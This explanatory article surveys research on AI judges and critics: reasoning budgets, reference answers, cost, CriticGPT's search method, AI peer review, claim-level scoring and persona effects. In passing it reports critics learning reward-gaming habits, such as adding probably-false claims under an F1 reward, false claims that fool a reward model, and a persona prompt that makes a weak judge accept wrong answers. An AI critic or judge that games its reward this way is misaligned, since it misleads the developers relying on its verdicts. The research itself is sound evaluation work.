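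SLMJury found mixed results for open-ended scoring, where there is no single right answer. On 80 MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4, which shares its base model but does not always reason first. On 1,600 news summaries, where the scores were compared with human ratings instead, Phi-4 did slightly better, at 0.52 against 0.48. Phi-4-Reasoning had also received extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

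### Why reference answers matter

Other experiments found that reasoning helped most in mathematics, where SLMJury found it least useful. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges with thinking mode on and off. The models chose between two RewardBench responses without a reference answer, and saw each pair in both orders. Thinking raised each model's average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 77.06 to 96.08 percent on the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, but only from 95.11 to 96.09 percent on ordinary chat.

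Both studies tested Qwen3-4B, so model size cannot explain the disagreement. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 points when it was given reference answers and raised it by 19 points when it was not. A judge that has the answer only needs to compare each solution with it, while a judge without one has to solve the problem or check each solution.

The two tasks also differ in that SLMJury asks for a verdict on one answer and RewardBench asks for a choice between two. But Jayarao and colleagues tested the effect of references directly. Reference answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B without thinking from 79.1 to 85.3 percent, more than half the way to the 89.7 percent it reached by thinking. The same references helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model less and the 0.6-billion one not at all. The smallest model did worse than chance on the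 hardest chat comparisons even when it reasoned, so neither references nor reasoning can make up for a judge that is too weak for the task.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gains relative to cost were largest in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes made judgments worse, in some cases because the judge considered irrelevant factors. A safety verdict depends heavily on knowing the policy, which a judge can't work out by thinking. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 95.34 percent on safety without thinking when given a rubric that spelled out what a good refusal contains, compared with 87.70 percent with thinking but no rubric.

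Thinking also made Qwen3-4B harder to mislead with length. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the verifiably worse response, the judge's consistency was 83.5 percent with thinking and 73.9 percent without. Soumik found that analysis did not reduce the preference for padding, but that test padded answers without changing their content. Reasoning can expose an error in a long answer, which doesn't help the judge when both answers are equally correct.

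### Budgets in between and frontier judges

SLMJury did not test any budget between 10 and 8,192 tokens. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) tested budgets in that range with Qwen3.5-4B, although the model was choosing among candidate answers to a question, not grading another model's work. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning at a set length and then made it choose. Up to 256 tokens of reasoning brought no significant gain, because the model spent the first tokens restating the task. Beyond 512, accuracy rose steadily and reached 94.8 percent at 4,096 tokens, with most of the improvement on hard, multi-step questions.

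*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that influences how much a model reasons but doesn't fix the number of tokens. The judges read records of AI agents using a computer, some with hundreds of screenshots. For every step, they decided which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the agent made progress on it and whether the agent completed it.

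The table shows how closely their decisions match human labels, measured by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The first three columns average over all four decisions, and the last two show Sol's results on two of them.

| Effort | Sol | Terra | Luna | Sol: subgoal completed | Sol: subgoal feasible |
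|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| Low | 78.4 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 86.8 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 80.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| High | 81.5 | 77.1 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 65.8 |
| Extra high | 82.0 | 79.3 | 74.5 | 93.8 | 65.3 |
| Maximum | 82.0 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 94.3 | 61.9 |

Terra and Luna were slightly worse judges at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a low limit may cut the reasoning short, which fits the finding that the first few hundred tokens can be unproductive.

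More reasoning effort greatly improved Sol's decisions about completed subgoals but made its decisions about feasibility worse. People marked 15.3 percent of the steps as having an infeasible subgoal. Sol marked 9.7 percent without reasoning and only 5.1 percent at maximum effort, so the extra reasoning strengthened its existing bias toward calling subgoals feasible.

The point at which more reasoning stops improving accuracy depends on the task. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged very long videos, and its accuracy rose from 51.7 percent at minimal reasoning effort to 59.2 percent at low effort. High effort nearly doubled the output again but added only half a percentage point, because the judge's main difficulty was finding the relevant evidence in the video.

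*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) tested an evaluator that looked for faults in answers requiring several steps of reasoning. Its F1 score for finding faults was 0.897 at low reasoning effort, 0.902 at medium and 0.962 at high, so nearly all of the improvement came between medium and high. Overall agreement with human labels rose only from 97.9 to 99.1 percent, a difference that is easy to dismiss when most answers pass.

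Extra reasoning effort made almost no difference to the accuracy of strong judges that had reference answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge 600 answers to very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the verified answers provided. Raising the effort from low to medium changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points.

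The design makes it hard to detect whether reasoning effort affects accuracy. For 553 of the 600 items, the answer key was the verdict that at least 90 percent of the judge configurations shared, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made counted as correct. The other 47 items, which the researchers settled by hand, are more informative. Changing the reasoning effort altered 13.5 percent of the verdicts on them but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, so corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

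### When the gain repays the cost

Laddha and colleagues express the cost of an evaluation run as:

C = N × (α × B_in + β × B)

N is the number of judgments, B_in the length of the prompt, B the number of tokens the judge writes, and α and β the prices of an input and an output token. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens, and a provider charges 1 dollar per million input tokens and 4 dollars per million output tokens. One SLMJury configuration would then cost:

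- With 10 output tokens: 64,824 × (500 × $0.000001 + 10 × $0.000004) = $35
- With 8,192 output tokens: 64,824 × (500 × $0.000001 + 8,192 × $0.000004) = $2,157

The longer run costs about 62 times as much. Laddha and colleagues report a nearly 800-fold saving from quick verdicts, but that figure leaves out the cost of the prompt and is based on the judge using its whole budget. If the judge wrote 500 tokens on average, the longer run would cost $162, less than five times as much as the quick one.

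The extra $127 would be well spent if reasoning raised accuracy by 10 points, as it did on RewardBench, because it would buy about 6,480 more correct verdicts at 2 cents each. On SLMJury's mathematics questions, however, reasoning made most of the judges less accurate.

Published figures for how much more reasoning uses differ partly because they measure different things. Jayarao and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B used 1.8 times as much computation with thinking as without it, including the computation for reading the prompt. Zhang and colleagues count tokens, and found that the same model used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many with reasoning, depending on the dataset. When the prompt is very long, the effort setting has less effect on the total cost. Each OSWorld-Pro record contained about 145,000 input tokens, so the total cost rose only from $189 with no reasoning to $250 at maximum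 effort, even though Sol wrote nearly six times as much.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had AI judges grade 200 olympiad proofs against reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions 84.0 percent of the time at both its default and its high reasoning setting, but the default run cost $7.07 and the high one $28.61. More reasoning effort helped the open model GPT-OSS-120B a great deal. At its highest setting, it averaged 85.1 percent over four runs at about $0.32 a run, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5 percent for $32.45. The reference solutions probably helped the cheap judge nearly match the expensive one. Grayzel cites work by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without references were about 10 percent less accurate than frontier ones.

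Since reasoning helps on some questions and not others, Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small model that uses each question and its two answers to determine whether the judge should reason. They trained it to maximise the share of correct verdicts while keeping average compute within a limit. If a quick verdict takes 1 unit of compute and a reasoned one takes 7, an average limit of 4 allows reasoning on half the questions.

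The questions a router receives in use may be harder, or take more computation to judge, than those in its training data. The method therefore gives extra weight to training examples where the verdict was wrong or took a lot of computation. For verdicts, the weight is proportional to exp((r̄ − r) / τ), where r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average of r, and τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one.

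On questions like those in its training data, the router matched or beat the accuracy of reasoning on every question, with about half the compute. On new benchmarks, it did better than turning reasoning on at random equally often. The gains from more compute shrank quickly. In one test with Qwen3-4B, raising the limit from 2 to 3 times the compute of quick verdicts increased accuracy from 85.5 to 86.7 percent, and raising it to 4 times brought no further gain.

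## What a longer critique gains and loses

A judge's reasoning leads to a single verdict, but a critique gives the reader a list of claims to check. Each extra claim may identify a real fault, which raises recall, or report a bug that doesn't exist, which lowers precision and sends a programmer looking for it.

### A toy model of the trade-off

Imagine a critic reviewing a program with one serious bug. Each claim has a 0.8 chance of being true and a 0.25 chance of naming that bug, regardless of the critic's other claims. For a critique with k claims:

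P(at least one false claim) = 1 − 0.8^k

P(naming the bug) = 1 − 0.75^k

| Claims | Chance of at least one false claim | Chance of naming the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% |
| 5 | 67% | 76% |
| 10 | 89% | 94% |

In this model 80 percent of claims are true at every length, but a longer critique is more likely to contain a false one. Later claims also add less. The second claim raises the chance of naming the bug by 19 percentage points and the fifth by only 8, though each has the same 20 percent chance of being false. The fifth claim is worth making only if missing the bug is at least 2.5 times as bad as dealing with a false claim.

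Real claims are not independent. A critic that misreads one function may write several false claims about it. If all five claims were either true together or false together, the chance of a critique containing any false claim would be only 20 percent, but a critique with one false claim would have five.

Some faults are also harder to notice than others, so further attempts tend to find the same easy ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviews of the same scientific papers. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9 percent of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made. Three AI reviewers together raised 46.3 percent, compared with the roughly 61 percent they would have raised if they had chosen their criticisms independently.

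Combining separate reviews can still help. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI code review, found that different runs of a model missed different defects, and that merging several reviews significantly improved detection.

### How CriticGPT measured the trade-off

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) made the first detailed measurement in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that reads a question and a code answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

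The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, they asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique named the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. They also gave an overall rating and were instructed to favour concise critiques. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on the reward model.

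On code with planted bugs, the contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they didn't know particular code libraries or because the bugs were hard. Part of the models' advantage therefore came from making more claims.

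CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. Across the project, critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and longer critiques were more likely to contain an invented one.

The study measures the benefit of length more reliably than the drawback, because raters agreed much more often about whether a critique named the planted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks.

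### Searching for a longer critique

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT had become cautious. It made fewer false claims, but on naturally occurring bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers used a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search to make them longer:

1. They add the marker that opens a quotation to the critique, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
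2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the end of each surviving critique, if necessary, and adds the marker again. The critic must now find another passage to criticise, and it writes four continuations of each critique, or eight in total.
4. Scoring, selection and continuation repeat until there have been four rounds. The first round gives 4 candidates and the other three give 8 each, for a total of 28.
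5. From all 28, the search selects the critique with the highest value of: reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Suppose three candidate critiques have 2, 4 and 5 highlights and reward scores of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.6. With a length modifier of 0.1, their totals are 1.7, 1.5 and 1.1, so the shortest critique wins. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.3 and 2.1, and the middle one wins. With 0.6, they are 2.7, 3.5 and 3.6, and the longest wins.

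The modifier lets a developer choose a balance without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which gave CriticGPT critiques averaging 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights, and used the setting with 4 as standard. Critiques with more highlights were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. They did not determine which balance would produce the best training data, because that would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

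The search depends on the reward model to filter out false claims, and the reward model was trained on human ratings. A false claim that regularly convinces raters would therefore pass the filter.

### Human and AI teams

The researchers let contractors edit critiques that CriticGPT had written. The contractors often deleted comments and less often reworded them or added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's. For the same comprehensiveness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than the model did alone at any search setting.

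The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than those of CriticGPT alone, so their advantage came from removing bad claims. Raters did not clearly value that removal. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for CriticGPT alone.

Better critiques also don't guarantee better decisions. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem worked. Critiques from an early version of the critic, which didn't use the search, did not significantly improve their choices. The critic usually couldn't find the bugs in such difficult code.

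The result was more favourable for answers from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem in one of these answers, a reviewer who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of flawless-rated answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

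OpenAI later put an AI code reviewer into regular use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of several complementary monitors. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that the developers favoured precision over recall to keep programmers' trust, and that OpenAI's own programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. A programmer can ignore a correct but trivial comment or act on a wrong one, so this percentage does not measure the reviewer's precision.

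A critic can also become more precise without becoming shorter. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) reported that reviews were much better when the model could see the whole code repository, not just the changed lines. *SWR-Bench* traced most false alarms to missing context and ignorance of a project's conventions.

### Accuracy and length in AI peer review

More recent evidence comes from scientific peer review, where the work is longer and more specialised. Organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it.

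In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. But respondents also rated them 0.38 points more likely to overemphasise minor issues and 0.22 points more likely to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, people complained that the AI reviews were too long and created extra work.

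These are opinions about accuracy, and the respondents knew which reviews came from AI. The AI reviews also gave no score or recommendation, which may have made authors more forgiving. Length could also have influenced the thoroughness ratings, and a separate trial of padded peer reviews tested this directly.

Biswas and colleagues also inserted 783 errors into published papers. A review from a single prompt found 42.9 percent of them, and the full system found 63.9 percent. We can't credit the improvement to longer reviews alone, because the full system also had more stages, a web search tool and the ability to run code. The stage devoted to errors about a paper's significance found 53.2 percent of them, but the final review reported only 44.8 percent, because the system dropped some correct criticisms when it combined its findings. The test did not count false criticisms, so it didn't measure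 precision.

Kim and colleagues measured precision directly by having 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, and for those that were at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism counted as fully positive if it received the top rating on all three.

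| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Average significance (0–2) | Fully positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 50.2 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 36.2 |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. This partly reflects length. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, and AI reviews averaged 4.2 while human reviews averaged 8.8. The limit probably made the AI reviewers look better on accuracy and significance, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. A reviewer who can list only five problems has a reason to leave out typos, while a human reviewer may include them and lower the average significance. In total, the scientists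 gave 544 fully positive ratings to the top-rated humans' criticisms and 259 to GPT-5.2's.

Minor complaints were still a problem under the limit. Of 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms, 46 about excessive or irrelevant demands, and 24 about vague or wordy reviews. Another 37 described the AI saying something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper explained its correction over eight lines and gave the equation.

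### When more criticisms don't reduce precision

Kim and colleagues also built an automated benchmark from 78 papers, which allows a more direct comparison of short and long reviews. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that an AI grader considers fully positive. Recall is the share of fully positive human criticisms that the reviewer also makes. The table compares the researchers' own tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, with OpenAIReview.

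| Tool and model | Maximum criticisms | Average number | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.60 | 93.8 | 26.6 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.35 | 95.5 | 42.3 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.73 | 71.5 | 39.0 |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 18.64 | 57.6 | 41.0 |

When GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 criticisms instead of 5, it made about twice as many, and recall rose by 16 points with no loss of precision. The lower limit had apparently excluded good criticisms. GPT-5.4 stopped well short of 15, so this test differs from CriticGPT's search, which forces the critic to keep finding passages to criticise.

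Of the two tools that use Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAIReview made four times as many criticisms as the other, but its recall was only 2 points higher and its precision was 14 points lower. This is a much worse trade-off than in the GPT-5.4 comparison, but it is also weaker evidence because the two tools differ in more than length.

The precision figures also depend on a lenient grader. It approved 88.9 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms in the benchmark, while the scientists rated 60.0 percent of that model's criticisms fully positive. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were much closer, at 53.4 and 50.2 percent. If the grader is especially lenient toward GPT models, it could miss a decline in the quality of GPT-5.4's later criticisms.

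### Longer reasoning and wordier critiques

A critic can also spend more words on reasoning without making more claims. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether models notice a flaw in a recommendation request when nobody asks them to look for one. In one example, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue has no information about type size. A good response points this out instead of inventing the missing detail.

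The benchmark has 4,623 such requests. For seven models with visible reasoning, the researchers sorted each model's responses into ten equal groups by reasoning length. The table describes the final answers in five of these groups. Full success means the answer noticed the flaw, identified its cause and handled it well.

| Group | Median reasoning tokens | Flaw noticed (%) | Full success (%) | Severe fabrication (%) |
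|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 930 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 2.7 |
| Second | 1,458 | 59.6 | 48.6 | 2.2 |
| Seventh | 2,828 | 62.9 | 39.1 | 3.5 |
| Ninth | 3,847 | 56.1 | 30.3 | 4.7 |
| Longest | 4,855 | 38.9 | 18.2 | 9.9 |

Models detected flaws most often when their reasoning was moderately long, but full success peaked at a much shorter length, and fabrication was most common after the longest reasoning. These are correlations, and models probably reason for longer about harder requests. When Chen, Wu and Chang adjusted for the model, type of flaw, dataset and input length, detection no longer fell at the longest reasoning lengths. Full success still fell, from 49.9 percent at the 20th percentile of reasoning length to 23.5 percent at the 95th.

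The adjustment can't remove every difference in difficulty. The researchers also limited output to 6,000 tokens, so some models may have had too few tokens left for a complete answer after long reasoning. Showing that long reasoning causes worse critiques would require a test that assigns different reasoning budgets to the same requests.

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the critique itself. They asked models to comment on 1,227 photographs from an online forum, where people's critiques averaged 54 words. Gemma-4-31B averaged 381 words without a limit and 49 when told to write 30 to 60. With the limit, its overlap with the wording of human critiques, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.101 to 0.163. Human critiques of the same photograph scored 0.147 against one another.

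The shorter critiques were more similar to human ones, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Competent photographers can notice different things in a picture, and a model can score well by repeating common phrases. On another measure, which is based on the text's general topic, Gemma scored 0.649 when given the photograph and 0.579 when given only the title and description.

LLM judges preferred the longer critiques. When the limit fell from 50–150 words to 30–60, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the models' critiques to human ones fell from 88.7 to 71.0 percent, and Claude Opus 5's share fell from 51.3 to 41.5 percent. The judges may be biased toward length, or the longer critiques may have contained more useful advice. The study can't show which, because it has no list of correct criticisms to check the critiques against.

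Even under the shorter word limit, the models were less selective than people. They mentioned composition in at least 91 percent of their critiques, compared with 48 percent for human critics. Their shorter critiques covered most of the same subjects as the longer ones, so a reader may save time without getting better-chosen criticisms.

### Scoring a critique claim by claim

A single score for a whole critique can't show whether the critic missed faults or invented them. Claim-level scoring separates these errors by splitting the critique into individual claims. *EnGRICH* (2026) has a model do the splitting, with instructions to attach an exact quotation to each claim, keep vague and unsupported claims, and not aim for a particular number of claims. The model doesn't see the human reference critiques, so they can't influence how it divides the text.

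An evaluator then checks whether each claim is true and important, and compares the claims with a reference list of known faults. Suppose a critique makes five claims, three of which match faults on a list of seven. Its precision is 3/5, or 60 percent, and its recall is 3/7, or 43 percent.

*PaperCritic* (2026), a method for training AI reviewers of scientific papers, counts each reference fault only once towards recall, so a critic gains no recall by repeating a point. An evaluator should also merge repeated claims before calculating precision. Otherwise, a critic with one true and one false claim could raise its precision from 50 to 75 percent by making the true claim three times.

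Scoring critiques against a reference list also causes errors, because the list can miss valid criticisms. Kim and colleagues found that 26 percent of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, but that scientists considered 81.8 percent of these correct. Counting them as false alarms would penalise longer critiques most when they found something new, as would counting unplanted faults as false alarms in seeded tests.

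References still help when a judge scores the whole critique. In *CRITICEVAL*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 human-checked reference critiques and found no sign that it then scored longer critiques higher. Without the references, its scores agreed much less closely with human judgments.

### Training critics to make fewer false claims

A critic's training affects whether its extra words are useful. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), critics suggested improvements to web pages. With the paper's proposed method, the revised pages had an average quality score of 38.5 after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest. For critics with other training objectives, the relation between length and quality was weaker or inconsistent. The researchers did not control critique length, so they present the result as descriptive.

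*PaperCritic* rewards a review with its F1 score, so a critic can't do well by listing everything or by making one safe criticism. But F1 discourages false claims less than it might appear to. If T of a critic's C claims match faults on a list of R, then:

F1 = 2T / (C + R)

Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching a new fault is greater than half the current F1. In the earlier example, F1 is 6/12, or 0.5, so adding a claim with a 30 percent chance of being right would raise the expected score to 6.6/13, or about 0.51. A critic trained on this reward would learn to include claims that are more likely to be wrong than right. *PaperCritic* also gives credit for sound points not on the reference list, so its exact threshold differs. A developer who wants few false alarms may still need a stronger penalty for wrong claims.

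A developer can also penalise length itself. *Sphinx* (2026), a system for reviewing code changes, compares the critic's output with a checklist of points and multiplies the reward by a factor that falls smoothly as the output becomes too long relative to the reference. This discourages padding but does not distinguish a false claim from a true one that the reference left out.

If the reward is too indirect, a critic may instead learn to criticise too little. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports experiments on grade-school maths where the reward depended on the answer another model gave after reading the critique. The critic became overly conservative and encouraged the other model to keep its original answers, including wrong ones.

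Developers can adjust this balance by changing the rewards for different kinds of correct verdict. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a larger reward for recognising wrong maths answers made the critic more likely to reject an answer when it was unsure. Its approvals became more reliable, but it approved fewer correct answers. A larger reward for recognising correct answers had the opposite effect.

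A strict critic can be useful when its approval serves as a training reward. *OS-Themis* (2026) considers critics that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts, and the critic approves 90 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures. Only 53 percent of the approved attempts are real successes. If a stricter critic approves 80 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures, that share rises to 80 percent. The stricter critic rewards slightly fewer successes and far fewer failures. If a critic is too strict, however, it rewards successes so rarely that the agent learns slowly or unstably.

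## What changes when a judge is given a persona

The simplest way to make a judge stricter is to tell it to be strict. This may help it recognise faults, or it may only lower every score. Similarly, an expert persona may make a judge write like a doctor without adding to its medical knowledge.

### Strict and lenient judges of right and wrong answers

Laddha and colleagues gave five of their small judges six personas, called Strict, Lenient, Industry, Logic, Safety and Helpfulness. In the Lenient prompt, for example, they told the judge to give partial credit and not to penalise minor errors. The judges assessed the same 64,824 answers as before, again with reference answers. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

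| Judge | Tokens | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Lowest and highest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10 | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 76.59, 87.08 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8,192 | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 78.34, 84.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 88.35, 89.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 87.71, 88.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 89.32, 89.40 |
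| Qwen3-14B | 8,192 | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 87.75, 88.24 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 89.33, 89.88 |
| Phi-4 | 8,192 | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 85.90, 87.26 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 86.69, 87.75 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8,192 | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 75.70, 87.44 |

The Lenient persona cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.79 to 76.59 percent at 10 tokens, because the judge began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible working. Laddha and colleagues treat this as a successful attack on a weak judge, but the judge could also have been following its instruction to be lenient. It had to answer "correct" or "incorrect", so it could give a wrong answer partial credit only by calling it correct.

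The Strict persona hurt Phi-4-mini the most. At 8,192 tokens, the model started rejecting correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 87.61 to 75.70 percent.

At 10 tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the six personas. Laddha and colleagues suggest that strong judges have learned a stable boundary between correct and incorrect answers. The reference answers probably also helped keep accuracy steady, since severity matters little when a judge only has to check whether two numbers match. But steady accuracy doesn't prove that the personas had no effect. If a lenient persona made a judge accept 50 more wrong answers and 50 more correct ones, its accuracy would stay the same.

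The 0.08-point range compares the personas only with one another, so it leaves out the main effect on Qwen3-4B. At 10 tokens, every persona raised that judge's accuracy above its no-persona level, by 0.79 to 2.18 points. Strict and Lenient give opposite instructions, but they raised it by 1.46 and 2.15 points respectively. The benefit therefore probably came from something all six personas share, such as the presence of a system prompt, rather than from their attitudes. A prompt of similar length with no role would have tested this.

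### Why longer reasoning may amplify a persona

When the judges could reason, the gap between the best and worst persona grew from 0.55 to 1.36 points for Phi-4 and from 1.06 to 11.74 points for Phi-4-mini. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the persona can influence the argument at each extra token of reasoning. A strict judge might express doubt about a correct step and, a few sentences later, treat the step as an established error.

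The gap also widened for Qwen3-14B, from 0.08 to 0.49 points, but narrowed for LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 10.49 to 6.15 points, and for Qwen3-4B, from 1.39 to 0.30 points.

Reasoning changed which persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score more. At 10 tokens, the Lenient persona lowered it by 10.20 points and the Strict persona by 0.12. At 8,192 tokens, the Lenient persona lowered it by 2.44 points and the Strict persona by 5.36. This may be because writing out the check exposes errors that a lenient judge would otherwise overlook, but also gives a strict judge more chances to find fault with a correct answer. Phi-4 doesn't fit this pattern. The Strict persona barely affected its score at either token limit, and the Lenient persona lowered it more when the model reasoned.

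The prompts also differed between the two token budgets, and the Qwen3 judges switched from always choosing the most likely next token to sampling at random. A cleaner test would vary only the budget.

### What a strict role does to scores

A judge's severity can affect the score of an essay much more than that of a maths answer. Song and colleagues tested six judges (GPT-4o-mini, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models) on 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries from the SummEval benchmark. The judges scored each text from 1 to 5 on several criteria, such as content and organisation for essays, and coherence and relevance for summaries. The reference scores were averaged human ratings.

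The role prompts contained scoring rules as well as an attitude. For essays, the strict judge had to assume the text had flaws and give no more than 3 on any criterion unless it found specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge had to give at least 3 unless it saw an obvious flaw.

RMSE rises both when a judge marks everything too low and when it makes erratic mistakes, but its square separates the two:

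RMSE² = (average error)² + variance of the errors

On essays, human scores averaged 3.486 and the strict judge's averaged 2.733, so the judge's average error was −0.753. Its RMSE was 0.973, so its mean squared error was 0.947. The average error accounts for 0.567 of that (0.753 squared), and the remaining 0.380 comes from errors that vary from essay to essay. The table shows the same calculation for the other judges, using a human average of 4.285 for summaries.

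| Task and judge | Mean score | RMSE | Squared error from score level | Remaining squared error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, neutral | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.020 | 0.395 | 0.504 |
| Essays, strict | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.567 | 0.380 | 0.499 |
| Essays, lenient | 3.572 | 0.582 | 0.007 | 0.331 | 0.478 |
| Summaries, neutral | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.122 | 0.343 | 0.458 |
| Summaries, strict | 3.672 | 0.884 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.447 |
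| Summaries, lenient | 4.228 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.245 | 0.417 |

The strict judge gives lower scores overall, which explains essentially all of its extra error on essays and about 80 percent on summaries. The rest of the extra error on summaries varies between texts.

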